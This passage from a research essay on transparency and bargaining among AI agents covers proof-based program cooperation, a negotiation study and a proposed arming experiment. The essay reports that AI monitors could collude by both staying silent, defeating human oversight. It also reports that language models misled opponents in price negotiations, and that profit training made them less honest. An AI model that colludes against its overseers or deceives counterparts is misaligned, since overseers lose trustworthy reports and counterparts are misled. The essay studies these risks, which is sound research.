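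Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DupocBot meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, DupocBot defects and the other cooperates. In the earlier arming example, an arms version of DupocBot would get 52.5 against a program that stays unarmed unless it can prove that the other will arm, and that program would get 45. Even full transparency may not protect an agent that cooperates whenever it can't prove its opponent will defect.

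Cooperation between agents can be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly interested in AI systems that people use to check on one another. Each system might do better by reporting the other's misconduct, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither reported than that both did. Cooperation then means that both stay silent and defeat human oversight, which the researchers call collusion. In that setting, their results are a reason to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

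### Language models that bargain with secrets

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models bargain over a cheap item such as a kilogram of rice. A buyer and a seller exchanged messages and price offers for up to six rounds. The buyer had a highest price it would pay, and the seller had a lowest price it would accept. In some negotiations both agents knew both limits, in others only one did, and in the rest each knew only its own. The experiment used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

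The agents reached a deal at least 97% of the time in every condition, so inspection could have prevented few breakdowns. But the buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a profitable deal always existed. The agents also had several rounds to adjust their offers, whereas the country in the earlier war example could make only one.

When the buyer and seller both knew each other's limits, they divided the gains almost equally. When only one side knew both limits, that side did worse with all five models, although theory predicts that it should do better. Uninformed buyers got 58–70% of the gains and uninformed sellers got 62–68%. The uninformed side tended to open with an ambitious offer, and the informed side made concessions. An agent might seek a similar advantage by refusing to look at the other's commitments, though the agents here did not choose to be uninformed.

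The informed agents also misled their opponents. A language model rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means helping the other side even to their own disadvantage. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when they alone knew both sides' limits. In one negotiation, a seller that could accept $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price".

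Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more from its deals, without rewarding it for deception. Training the buyer lowered prices by 45% of the available gains, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Training the seller raised prices by 35–47%, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In one version, buyers paid more on average than the item was worth to them. Training the model to play both roles against itself led to fewer deals and reduced the two sides' combined gains by up to 14% of what was available.

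An agent trained this way might also exaggerate its ability to do harm, which would make verification more valuable to its opponent. But the experiment can't show how agents respond to real threats, because both sides always got zero if they failed to agree. With those payoffs, the split-the-surplus rule also predicts an equal split, so the equal split under full information isn't evidence that language models ignore threats.

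### The experiment that would test arming

None of these studies both varies transparency and lets AI agents choose how much destructive capacity to acquire:

| Experiment | Who plays | Can they arm? | What varies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abbink and colleagues, rockets** | People | Yes | Whether arms are visible |
| **Smith and colleagues** | People | Yes | Destructiveness and price of arms |
| **Herbst and colleagues** | People | No | Relative strength and bargaining rules |
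| **Abbink and colleagues, preventive war** | People | No | Shift in power, binding promises |
| ***Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*** | Language models | No | Agents' instructions |
| **Duclaux and colleagues** | Fixed programs | No | Information about the opponent |
| **Miceli-Barone and colleagues** | Language models | No | Knowledge of price limits |

A direct test could use the earlier example in which two sides divide 100 units. Before the talks, each language model could pay $h^2/40$ for a tool that destroys $h$ of the other's units without benefiting its owner. Each would also write a program that makes its demand and decides whether to use the tool if the talks fail. The researchers would vary separately whether the agents can see each other's tools and whether they can read each other's programs. The half-unit rule predicts that each agent would build the following capacity:

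| | Programs hidden | Programs readable |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools hidden** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tools visible** | 2 | 10 |

The prediction of 2 assumes that each agent sees a 20% chance that the other would use its tool. The most informative case is when everything is visible, where the predicted capacity is 0 instead of 10 if agents write programs that refuse to give in to threats and their opponents read those programs before arming.

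In some runs, the researchers should assign the tools at random instead of letting agents buy them. Transparency could then affect only the bargaining, so a comparison with the other runs would show how much of its effect comes from agents' decisions to arm. Other runs could use a tool that captures units as well as destroying them. Agents should want this tool even when nobody can see it. The researchers should also include models trained for profit, and describe the game in unfamiliar terms so that the models don't just repeat strategies from their training data. Each agent's final payoff, minus the price of its tool, would show whether fewer breakdowns made up for any extra spending on arms.
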